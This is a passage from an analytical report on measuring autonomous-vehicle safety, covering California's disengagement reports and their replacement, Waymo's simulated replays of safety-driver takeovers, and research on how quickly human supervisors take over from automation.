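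The same letter opposed a proposed duty to describe what type of incident would have happened without the disengagement, on the grounds that this required speculation. It does, but the collision estimate in the previous section depends on the same kind of judgement.

### The published rates

Disengagement rates differed widely between companies. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* shows that Waymo and Cruise each drove more than a million miles over 24 months of testing, with about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Pony AI had about 0.2 and Zoox about 0.6. Aurora reported 10.6 per 1,000 autonomous miles for 2019, a figure its chief executive discussed in a company post (Urmson, 2020, *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*).

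*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* reports that the lowest disengagement rate of any company fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. Aurora's rate was about 140 times the lowest. The paper estimates the US crash rate in 2018 at 4.7 per million miles. If about one in sixteen disengagements at the lowest rate had prevented a crash, the vehicle without human intervention would have crashed about as often as the average US car, not counting any crashes that did happen. The disengagement reports do not show what share actually prevented a crash.

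### What researchers found in the reports

Researchers who wanted to know why automated driving fails studied disengagements because these were much more common than crashes. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) summarises several of their studies. Five years before the Waymo safety case paper, Favarò and other colleagues (2018) sorted the contributing factors into a taxonomy and charted how often disengagements happened and how that changed over time.

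Banerjee and colleagues (2018) combined disengagement and crash reports from 2014 to 2017. The reports covered 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes over more than a million autonomous miles, or roughly one disengagement every 200 miles and 127 disengagements for every crash. They found that the primary causes of disengagements were perception, decision and control errors in the machine-learning system. They also concluded that test drivers had to stay as alert as people driving ordinary cars.

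The finding about causes should be treated with caution. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that the published data are not enough to identify the underlying cause of a failure, although a developer could do so from the logs. When a company reports that its car failed to detect a pedestrian, an outside reader cannot tell whether the fault lay in a trained model or a dirty lens. The reports also probably understate sensor failures, because a second sensor may compensate for the first, or nobody may notice the failure. A developer who wants to use disengagements as evidence about one component should therefore work from its own logs.

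Banerjee and colleagues also found that the test vehicles had between 15 and 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers. A range this wide suggests that a single industry-wide comparison means little, especially with only 42 crashes spread over several companies. Part of the gap may also come from reporting, because California required testers to report every accident, while human drivers often don't report minor ones.

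Early researchers had to read the reports by hand, which became impractical as the fleets grew. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used software to extract the important information from each description in the 2023 reports. He then grouped similar entries using k-means clustering and labelled each group by hand according to what had led to the disengagements. This can show a regulator which problems companies mention most often. But the groups depend on wording, and two companies may describe the same fault differently. The largest group is also not necessarily the most dangerous, since it may consist mostly of takeovers that prevented no harm.

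### How a safer system can look worse

Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 autonomous miles. Both systems make some errors that would cause a collision if the driver didn't intervene. Company A's system makes half as many of these errors per mile as Company B's on every type of road, and both companies' drivers catch all of them.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Highway miles | 20,000 | 90,000 |
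| City miles | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous errors per 1,000 highway miles | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Dangerous errors per 1,000 city miles | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Necessary takeovers | 41 | 19 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 164 | 19 |
| Reported disengagements | 205 | 19 |
| Reported rate per 1,000 miles | 2.05 | 0.19 |

Company A tests mostly in the city because it needs to improve there. This choice alone gives it more than twice as many necessary takeovers as Company B. It also tells its drivers to take over early, so they make four precautionary takeovers for every necessary one, compared with one for Company B's drivers. Company A reports every takeover, while Company B reviews its takeovers and reports only the necessary ones. As a result, Company A's reported rate is about eleven times higher than Company B's, even though its system is safer.

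If both companies published their mileage and disengagements by road type, readcould correct for the routes. Company A would have 2.5 disengagements per 1,000 city miles and 0.25 per 1,000 highway miles, compared with 1.0 and 0.1 for Company B. Company A would still look two and a half times worse on both road types, because the drivers' habits and the reporting policy would still distort the comparison.

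Aurora's figures show the route problem in a real fleet. In 2019 the company drove 39,729 miles in California, about 13,400 of them autonomously, so its rate of 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 autonomous miles represents roughly 142 disengagements. The rate in 2018 was 11.5. Urmson wrote that a typical mile in 2019 had about three times as many vehicles and nearly ten times as many pedestrians as in 2018, and that the similar rate was "by design".

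A company with one of the worse rates had an obvious reason to say this. But if the traffic figures are right, a flat rate on much harder routes could reflect real progress. With so few events, the fall from 11.5 to 10.6 could easily be due to chance.

Comparing one company's disengagement reports over time is more reliable than comparing companies, provided that its routes, driver instructions and reporting policy stay the same. Public rankings give managers a reason to change these. The easiest way to lower the number of disengagements is to tell drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes the test more dangerous.

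### The case for keeping the reports

The reports were public, appeared every year and covered every company that tested in the state. A rate that doubled could prompt a regulator or a journalist to ask why, even if the rate did not measure safety. Without the reports, outsiders have to rely on whatever each company chooses to publish.

San Francisco has had more experience of autonomous vehicles than most cities. In *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025), the SFCTA asked the DMV to set performance standards for rates of disengagements, collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilised vehicles. It also asked for mileage by place, road type and time of day, because all these rates vary with the driving context.

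It also objected that companies had to report disengagements under testing permits but not after deployment, which made it impossible to follow a system from one stage to the next. It asked the DMV to publish all the data the agency received, arguing that companies in California had abused confidentiality claims.

Mark Gruberg, a board member of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance, told a DMV hearing that disengagement and braking reports offered valuable insights into performance. He said Waymo's cars had driven cautiously at first but had recently made illegal turns and failed to yield. In its *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025), the city's transport agency, SFMTA, noted a shift away from the DMV's leadership in making data available to independent researchers.

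These arguments support publishing records of individual events more than ranking companies by rate. SFCTA's proposal would have corrected for routes, but a fixed standard for disengagement rates would have penalised a company like Company A for having careful drivers.

### Why California dropped them

At first the DMV planned to expand the reports. Its April 2025 proposal would have made disengagement reporting monthly, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' trade group, had already questioned whether disengagements were valid for assessing safety in comments on an earlier draft. Industry opposed the new proposal too. The truck developers Kodiak and Stack told the DMV that disengagements were not reliable indicators, and Volvo's autonomous unit asked it to focus on safety-relevant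 events.

In December 2025 the California DMV changed its position and supported replacing disengagement reports, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. Commenters had wanted to avoid "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations". After further changes in early 2026, the state adopted the rules, Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department "no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful metric" of safety performance. It accepted the industry's argument that disengagements were less closely related to safety than the two alternative metrics, immobilisations and system failures, because drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons.

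In the same document, the DMV describes the old rule as requiring companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones. But the 2024 definition covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required, so a driver who switched the system off at the end of a shift had nothing to report. If companies were reporting such events anyway, the DMV could have clarified the definition. Its reasons therefore support improving the disengagement report about as well as they support repeal. In the DMV's defence, the phrase "safe operation requires" is hard to enforce, and a cautious company would tend to report too much.

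### What the new rule requires

The new reports cover what the California DMV calls a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does in real time, including steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres. The DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the final text, defines a system failure as a malfunction in the ADS or another vehicle system that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its part of this task "on a sustained basis". This includes situations where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited".

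A company must report each time a test driver takes over in response to such a failure. It must file a report every month, even if there were no failures. For each takeover, it gives the time, the coordinates to four decimal places and a plain-language description of the cause. The cause must fit listed categories, which include software issues, hardware issues, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. The DMV can ask for more, including up to 30 seconds of sensor information from before the event.

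Companies must report these failures even if their simulations predict that nothing would have happened. This removes one way Company B could have lowered its count.

The duty to report system failures began 120 days after the rules took effect and applies to companies with a permit to test with a driver. Companies testing without a driver report immobilisations instead. The DMV's replies to Kodiak, Stack and Volvo divide the duties by automation level, with system failures reported for level 3 and immobilisations for levels 4 and 5. If that were the rule, neither duty would cover a level 4 car with a safety driver, because the definition of immobilisation covers only driverless operation. The adopted text avoids this gap by dividing the duties by permit.

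Companies must also report their mileage every month. But SFMTA noted that the DMV had not acted on its request for mileage by county and large city, so readers still cannot properly account for differences in routes.

### A bad decision without a malfunction

Suppose a test car misjudges a gap and begins to turn across a cyclist's path, although its sensors and computers are working and its software is running as written. The safety driver brakes. Under the old definition, the company had to report this takeover because the driver had to intervene for the car to operate safely. Whether the company must still report it depends on what "malfunction" means.

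Several parts of the text suggest that it need not. A misjudged gap is a single mistake, which is hard to describe as a malfunction that prevents reliable driving "on a sustained basis". The driver must also have acted in response to a system failure, and "failure" normally implies that something has stopped working. In its reasons, the California DMV said that the new reports leave out every takeover not made in response to such a failure, and that this reduces the reporting of "non-safety-relevant events". Routine takeovers fit that description, but the takeover that saved the cyclist was relevant to safety.

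Other parts of the definition support a broader reading. Planning a manoeuvre belongs to the dynamic driving task, so a car that plans a dangerous turn is arguably driving in a "degraded" way. The definition introduces its examples with "not limited to", and it lists the actions of other road users as a cause, which would make little sense if only broken components counted. If engineers later trace the misjudged gap to a software defect, it becomes much easier to call it a malfunction.

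The public comments and the DMV's replies leave it unclear how broad the new definition is. Tesla asked the DMV to narrow it by excluding undefined terms and non-critical events. The DMV refused, saying this could omit safety-critical events, but in the same reply it described the definition as focused on malfunctions. Zoox asked the DMV to drop the plain-language descriptions and limit the reports to fallback events, where someone or something has to take over the driving or bring the vehicle to a safe stop. The DMV also refused this request. SFMTA did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagement reports, but it called the new term "entirely subjective" and possibly more problematic than the old one.

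The table applies the old definition, Apple's proposal and the new rule to five events, on the most natural reading of each.

| Event | Old rule | Apple's proposal | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planned test ends | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| A sensor drops out and autonomous mode ends, with no effect on safety | Reported | Not reported | Probably not reported |
| The main sensor fails and the driver takes over | Reported | Reported | Reported |
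| Another car approaches too fast and the driver takes over | Reported if safety required it | Not reported | Reported only if a system failure prompted it |
| The car turns across a cyclist without any malfunction and the driver brakes | Reported | Reported, unless the company calls it discretionary | Unclear, probably not reported |

The narrower reading seems more natural, and a company could adopt it in good faith. The new reports would then omit many of the events that matter most to a claim that the vehicle can drive without human help. They would mostly show how often equipment and software break down, and a system that works as designed but drives badly could have no reported events.

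The other new reports would only partly fill the gap. Companies must report hard braking, but only in autonomous mode and on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. A safety driver who presses the brake often ends autonomous mode by doing so. SFMTA also pointed out that almost no roads in San Francisco except freeways have a limit that high. Collision reports cover cases where the driver failed to prevent a crash. The DMV can request information about any incident, but it first has to learn about it.

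The DMV could clarify whether a bad driving decision counts as a software issue without changing the regulation. Companies file the new reports on an electronic template, and the DMV could include the answer in the data dictionary that defines each entry. SFMTA asked the DMV to release the templates for public review because it appeared that only manufacturers would receive them.

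## Replaying interventions in simulation

The DMV learns that a driver took over and roughly why, but the developer also has the car's logs of what the sensors detected and what the software was planning. Engineers can use these logs to simulate the drive without the takeover. This counterfactual replay can supply *pᵢ*, the chance that a given takeover prevented a collision, for the earlier collision estimate.

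*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact between a Waymo car and anything else in part of the Phoenix area, and every contact that simulated replay predicted would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. The cars drove at all hours on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. All the authors worked for Waymo. Apple told the DMV that this kind of replay was speculation.

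### How Waymo replays a takeover

Schwall and colleagues count any switch out of automated mode as a disengagement, which is broader than California's old definition. Only a tiny fraction of these have anything to do with safety, but Waymo analyses all of them in the same way:

1. Restart the software. Engineers give the driving software the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration from before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data.
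2. Simulate the car's path. The software drives on for a few seconds as if nobody had touched the controls.
3. Check for overlap. Engineers compare the simulated car's positions with the recorded positions of everyone else. If the paths never overlap, the replay counts as no contact.
4. Model the reactions. If they do overlap, a model of human collision avoidance replaces the other road user's recorded path, and engineers check again.
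5. Grade the severity. If there is still a contact, its grade depends on what the car hit or what hit it, the impact speed and the angle.

Schwall and colleagues explain the fourth step with an example. A car detects a pedestrian on the sidewalk near a crosswalk and starts to slow down. The safety driver judges that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the vehicle behind never has to brake. In the replay, the software slows down a lot for the pedestrian, and the vehicle behind follows its recorded path and hits the simulated car. A real driver would probably have braked. The simulation therefore uses a model of the following driver, who reacts to the slowing car by braking or swerving after a realistic delay.

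In the models, people respond when events differ from what they expected, within the limits of human braking and steering. Waymo has separate models for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists, and for different situations, such as a vehicle braking ahead or someone emerging from behind an obstruction. It calibrated them using recordings of collisions and near-collisions in everyday driving.

The simulations in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) avoid having to model human behaviour by keeping the other vehicle on a predetermined path whatever the automated car does. The same approach would produce a false collision in the pedestrian example.

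### What a count of real contacts misses

The data cover 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. There were 20 real contacts, and another 27 disengagements led to contact in the replay. Two of the real contacts happened after a takeover and would have been somewhat worse without it, so Schwall and colleagues count them by their simulated outcomes, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in the replay.

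The severity grades come from ISO 26262 and run from S0, where no injury is expected, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse. Schwall and colleagues split S1 by whether an airbag deployed, or would have deployed, in any vehicle.

| Severity | Actual | Simulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| S1, no airbag | 1 | 8 | 9 |
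| S1, airbag | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| S2 or S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 18 | 29 | 47 |

The 20 real contacts amount to 3.2 per million miles, and adding the simulated ones raises the rate to 7.6. For contacts severe enough to deploy an airbag, the rate rises from 0.49 to 1.3 per million miles. If the replays are accurate, a release dossier that counted only real crashes would have understated the airbag rate by a factor of 2.7.

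Counting only actual contacts would also have given a misleading picture of the kinds of crash to expect. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Only one was an angled collision, which usually involves crossing or turning vehicles, compared with 14 of the 29 simulated contacts. A safety driver can brake for a car that turns across the road, but can do little about a car approaching from behind at a red light. The difference matters because angled collisions account for 24% of fatal collisions on comparable US urban roads, and rear-end collisions for only 5%.

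In all eight airbag-level events, another road user broke a rule or made a mistake, such as driving the wrong way at night or running a red light. Schwall and colleagues conclude that some collisions caused by human drivers will be unavoidable while automated cars share the road with them. This is surely true in general, but Waymo's safety drivers avoided or softened the five simulated events in this group, so those were not all unavoidable. Schwall and colleagues note that these drivers had good records and extra training, and could give their full attention to the road, so we can infer little from their performance about the average motorist.

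The driverless miles add almost no information. They include one contact, in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind and the other vehicle's airbag deployed. At 7.6 contacts per million miles, 65,000 miles would produce half a contact on average, so one is unsurprising. Waymo also chose the end date to include this collision, which was candid but makes the driverless rate unsuitable for comparisons.

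### One reaction for each road user

The human models are deterministic, so the same situation always produces the same reaction, and each takeover in effect gets a *pᵢ* of either 0 or 1. Real people's reaction times vary. Suppose a following driver has 1.5 seconds to react and the modeled driver takes 1.2. The replay shows no contact, even if one real driver in ten would have been too slow. If the following driver has only 1 second, the replay shows a contact, though some real drivers would have reacted in time.

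These errors may not cancel out, because there are far more zeros than ones. The 27 simulated contacts came from fewer than 0.1% of disengagements, so there were more than 27,000 disengagements. If the rest had an average chance of contact of one in a thousand, they would add about 27 contacts, as many as the replays found. The true average may be much lower, since many disengagements are routine, but yes-or-no results cannot show that.

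Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some disengagements that looked harmless might have ended in a collision if the other driver had been distracted. They chose deterministic models for transparency and simplicity, and suggest assigning probabilities as a future improvement. Their choice was reasonable for a public paper, but in a release decision the added complexity of probabilities seems worth it, at least for the close calls.

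The order of the steps creates another bias, which the paper doesn't discuss. Because the reaction model runs only when paths overlap, it can remove contacts but never add them. For example, if another car drifts towards the test car's lane and the safety driver swerves, the other driver may notice the swerve and pull back. In the replay, the test car drives straight on, but the other car still pulls back as it did in the recording, so the paths don't overlap and the replay counts as no contact. Without the swerve, the other driver might not have pulled back. An assessor could check for this bias by asking the developer to run the reaction model on a sample of disengagements without overlap.

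Analysts sometimes decide how another road user would react instead of using the model. In the wrong-way event, they assumed that the oncoming driver was badly impaired or tired and would do nothing to avoid a collision. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop in its lane and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. The assumption was cautious because it added a collision to the total, but such judgements could also remove one, so a dossier should list every case where analysts departed from the model.

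### Models that belong to the developer

Waymo's models of human behaviour are proprietary. An outsider can read the descriptions of the 47 contacts, but cannot rerun the replays or examine the thousands that ended without contact. A company that wants to launch a service has an incentive to assume that the people around its cars are alert and skilful, because such people avoid collisions that the car would otherwise have.

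Waymo built the models on published research into driver behaviour, and Schwall and colleagues invited other researchers to review the events and draw their own conclusions. Waymo has since been more open. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a newer model of how human drivers avoid collisions, developed by Waymo and Delft University of Technology. Four of its authors worked for Waymo, and the university received Waymo funding for part of the research. Publishing a model lets others test it but is not itself an independent test. Even if a model were well tested, Waymo would still need evidence that its replays use it correctly.

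A developer who follows UL 4600 has to argue that its simulator can be trusted for the specific use, in this case simulating a few seconds of traffic after a takeover, and not just that it is realistic in general. The developer also has to state how large the simulator's errors are in that use.

An assessor could start with the number of overlaps before the reaction models ran. Schwall and colleagues report only the contacts that remained afterwards. If there were 40 overlaps and 27 contacts, the models matter fairly little, but if there were 2,000 overlaps, nearly all the predicted safety depends on simulated people avoiding the vehicle.

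The developer could also test the simulator on events with a known outcome. It would pick moments when nobody took over, start a replay at each one as if someone had, and compare the result with what really happened. The developer could easily collect thousands of these tests, which would show whether the simulated car and people behave like real ones. Most of the moments would be uneventful, so the tests would provide less evidence about emergencies. Real near-misses without a takeover would be the most useful cases.

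### Takeovers that came too early

If a cautious safety driver takes control six seconds before the software would have made a mistake, a five-second replay ends before the mistake happens, and the takeover counts as harmless.

The longer a replay runs, the less relevant the recording becomes, because other road users have more time to act differently from how they did in it. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) restarts its simulations only shortly before a failure, at a point set by the car's minimum reaction time, because an earlier restart could change the whole course of events. This works when the researchers already know when the failure happens. In a takeover replay, the safety driver determines the starting point, and there may be no failure to work back from.

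The sensor data also become less accurate as the paths separate. The recordings show what was visible from where the human drove the car, not from where the software would have taken it. This could matter greatly for hidden hazards. In two of the simulated airbag-level collisions, a vehicle pulled out of a driveway from behind an obstruction, and a small difference in the test car's position could have changed when that vehicle came into view.

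Waymo responds that its replays are much more realistic than invented scenarios because they use real behaviour up to the moment of the takeover and simulate only a few seconds. This is convincing for late takeovers, but for early ones it would help to report near-misses as well as contacts. Waymo looks for near-misses in its analysis, but the 2020 paper reports only contacts. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* has a separate category for cases where the car avoids a collision but the time to collision falls to 0.5 or less. Developers could also have a category for replays that ended too soon to show anything, instead of counting them as safe.

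### Old software or new

Engineers can replay a takeover using either the software the car was running at the time or a newer version. Waymo used the original version for its published results. The newer software had been improved using lessons from the same takeovers, so testing it on them could have overstated its performance.

The results describe Waymo's cars in 2019, not the version about to be released. If Waymo updated the software during that year, the results cover more than one version. Waymo also adds takeovers to a library of regression tests for new software, but passing those tests doesn't show how the new version handles situations its engineers haven't studied.

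The company could set aside a random share of each month's takeovers and withhold them from the engineers who develop the software. The approver could then see how the release candidate performs on them in simulation. Each batch would lose its value once the engineers had seen the results, so the company would need a steady supply of new takeovers. These are easy to collect during a large test programme with safety drivers, but harder to collect after the drivers leave.

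### Severe crashes

Schwall and colleagues say that 6.1 million miles are too few to draw meaningful conclusions about S2 and S3 events. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues instead started from crashes known to be fatal. They reconstructed 72 that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and replaced the human drivers one at a time with Waymo's software.

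In 52 simulations, the software replaced the person whose unexpected manoeuvre started the crash, and it avoided every collision. To do so, it only had to avoid repeating that person's mistake. The other 39 simulations were a harder test because the software had to respond to the mistake. It prevented 82% of those collisions and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo car from behind, much as in the original crash.

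The authors warn that running each case once, from a police report, leaves considerable uncertainty. Replaying human crashes shows whether the software copes with situations in which people crashed, but the software may also make mistakes that people would never make. Takeovers are a better place to look for those. The two kinds of replay therefore complement each other, and a good result in one does not make up for a bad result in the other.

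### Comparing the replays with driverless driving

Waymo now has a large driverless record to compare with its predictions. According to its public safety data, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, including 92.1 million in Phoenix. The table compares rates for the Phoenix area. The 2019–20 rates come from the counts above, and the other two come from Waymo's data.

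| Phoenix area | Airbag-level crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| 2019–20, actual only | 0.49 |
| 2019–20, actual and simulated | 1.3 |
| Driverless, to June 2026 | 0.30 |
| Human benchmark | 1.32 |

The replay evidence suggests that the 2019 software without a safety driver would have been about as safe as the average human driver. With only eight events, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.6, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about half to twice the human rate. The real crashes alone would have suggested a rate 63% below the human rate. The comparison is rough because the service area has grown since 2019 and Waymo adjusts the benchmark to match where its cars drive now.

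The later driverless rate is closer to the count of real crashes than to the replay estimate. Chance is unlikely to explain its gap from the replay estimate, because at a true rate of 0.30, the probability of eight or more such events in the 2019–20 mileage is less than one in a thousand. The replays could have been too pessimistic, the software could have improved, or both. Waymo spent the following years improving the software, partly by using these same events, and crash rates alone cannot separate the two explanations.

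The types of crash give a little more information. The 2020 data contained no real or simulated contacts in which the car left the road or hit a fixed object. This pattern has held in the later record for all cities, where Waymo has had no single-vehicle crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 54 expected from human drivers. However, the real miles supported that prediction as much as the replays did. Five of the eight airbag-level events in 2020 were angled collisions, but only 12 of the 79 in the later record were intersection crashes, compared with 241 expected from human drivers. This could mean that engineers fixed the weakness the replays exposed, or that the replays exaggerated it.

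Minor contacts, by contrast, were more frequent than the 7.6 per million miles in the 2020 data. Victor, Kusano and colleagues, in *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, reported 20 contacts in the first million driverless miles. Nobody reported an injury, and only two were serious enough to compare with a national database of police-reported crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. These miles included parts of California, and 40% of the contacts involved parking. A contact rate from one place apparently doesn't transfer well to another, even for the same company.

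A newer study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, improves the comparison with human drivers by adjusting for when and where the cars drive. Human crash rates are much higher late at night, and Waymo does a larger share of its driving at those hours and in dense areas. Over 127 million driverless miles driven up to September 2025, the adjusted results showed 82% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, 86% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. Waymo announced in *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) that *Traffic Injury Prevention* had accepted its two studies of time and location after peer review. This is strong evidence that the cars crash less often than people do, but weaker evidence for replay, because the study compares the cars with people and not with what the replays predicted.

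A close match between predicted and actual rates would support the method but not prove it. Errors can cancel, for example if the simulated software performs too poorly and the simulated people are too alert. The comparison also has a selection effect. Waymo says it uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether software is ready for release, then treats the driverless record as a check on that process. Only software that passed therefore has a driverless record. If a good version were rejected because of a wrong replay result, there would be no driverless record to reveal the mistake.

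A more convincing test would fix the prediction in advance. The developer would replay takeovers from the exact version it planned to release, publish the predicted rate for a named area, and compare it with the actual rate over the first driverless miles there. If it correctly predicted 7.6 contacts of any kind per million miles, about 1.3 million miles would give the developer an 80% chance of ruling out a rate twice as high with 95% confidence. For airbag-level crashes at 0.30 per million miles, the same test would take about 33 million miles, by which time the software would probably have changed. It is therefore more practical to test the method on minor contacts, and predictions about severe ones need a further argument.

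### Independent checks

Outside researchers have mostly checked the driverless record, not the replays. The most thorough check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. IIHS researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin.

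The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted two caveats. The cars did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and they often drove empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Driving empty affects injury rates more than the overall crash rate.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses the same federal reports but compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it needs no mileage data and can include every company that files reports. Its results are broadly consistent with those of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in which intersection crashes showed the largest reduction. This gives some outside support for the pattern of crash types in Waymo's own data, but not for the replays.

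An early comparison from San Francisco shows why a method like replay is needed. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives 15.7 crashes per million miles for automated cars with safety drivers, almost the same as for Uber drivers. The rate was 14.1 for Waymo's driverless cars and 58.6 for Cruise's driverless pilot. These rates probably rest on few crashes. If the gap is real, removing the safety driver affected the two companies very differently, and the crash rate with safety drivers did not predict that difference.

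An outsider would first need another company's driverless mileage to test its replays. IIHS notes that federal reporting rules don't require companies to disclose this mileage, and that only Waymo does so voluntarily. California's new rules require monthly mileage reports, which may make such a test possible there if the company also publishes what its replays predicted.

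## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Replays estimate what a vehicle would have done without its safety driver. During the trial, however, the driver is the main protection against the system's errors, and whoever approves the trial has to believe that this protection works. In the shuttle example, the collision rate was *e* × *m*, where *e* is the rate of errors that would end in a collision and *m* is the share of those errors that the driver fails to catch. Takeover logs and replays mostly provide evidence about *e*. Evidence about *m* comes from experiments on people who supervise automation and from the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

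### What the safety case must show

A safety case that relies on a supervisor rests on the claim that this person will catch the machine's dangerous errors. To do that, the supervisor must notice the error, decide that it calls for action, act in time and avoid making matters worse. Evidence for one of these steps is only weak evidence for the others. For example, a camera can show that a driver was watching the road, but not that the driver understood what was about to happen.

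*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) outlines a safety case for road tests with a human supervisor. In a post about the paper, Koopman (2019) says that a credible case should show that the supervisor is alert and can respond in time, that the supervisor manages failures adequately, and that the system fails in ways that people can supervise effectively.

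The last requirement is that developers know how much time their system's errors leave for a response, as well as how often they happen. If 5% of a car's dangerous errors leave only half a second before impact, *m* cannot be much below 5%, however good the driver is. The same applies to pilots and remote operators, although their response times and workloads differ.

### How long people take to respond

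*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. In each study, a car drove itself until an alert or an event on the road required the participant to take over. Takeover time is the time from the alert or event until the participant brakes, steers or presses a button.

The studies reported 520 average takeover times, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. A car travelling at 45 mph covers about 180 feet in that time. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because drivers take longer when they have more time. The slowest participants had a 60-second countdown. A driver may therefore take over slowly only because they checked the mirrors first, or quickly because there was an emergency. Some of the studies found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or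 steered dangerously hard.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study:

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| An alert instead of no alert | −0.58 s |
| Driver could anticipate the alert | −0.54 s |

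The results for closed eyes and anticipated alerts each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect.

Unlike most of these participants, safety drivers often get no alert, because a system that has misjudged a situation may not detect its own mistake. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from tests without an alert. But the participants had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, while a developer can tell its safety drivers to keep theirs close to the controls.

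The 34 averages from tests without an alert had a mean of 2.40 seconds, slightly shorter than the 2.75 seconds for tests with one. Alerts sped people up in the table's direct comparisons, so the difference in means does not show that alerts slow people down. Tests without an alert more often used partial automation, where the participants were supposed to be watching the road anyway.

An average is also of limited use in a safety case, because collisions come from the slowest responses. Suppose drivers have five seconds to respond to a system error, and 99 respond in 2.5 seconds while one takes 12. The average is about 2.6 seconds, which looks fine, but one driver in a hundred would crash. If that driver never responded, the average would improve to 2.5 seconds, because the reported averages leave out people who did not react.

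Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so a long average is some evidence that very slow responses may occur. However, they say their analysis cannot be used to infer the likelihood of a crash or to set a safe time budget. They ask researchers to publish the time for each takeover, which would make such estimates easier.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

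Takeover time combines noticing, deciding and acting, so it does not show which step went wrong when someone responds too late. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments, using cars with highly reliable automation that the drivers had to supervise. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Some drivers did not act in time even though they were looking at the hazard.

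The drivers received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 19% to 39%. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020), a presentation from Volvo Cars, gives the same counts.

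*Automation Expectation Mismatch* attributes the crashes to wrong expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act.

A safety case should not use the 28% as the value of *m* for safety drivers, who have special training and whose job is to expect errors. The test also used only one type of conflict, which was designed to be a surprise. But a safety driver in the shuttle trial could make the same mistake, seeing the child step out from behind the cart, assuming that the shuttle has detected her too, and waiting for it to brake.

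Developers also have a reason to want the driver to wait before taking over, because waiting produces better evidence about the shuttle. But it also leaves less time to prevent a collision. Instructions on when to take over therefore affect both the trial's safety and the value of its results, so an approver should see them alongside the takeover log.

### What short experiments leave out

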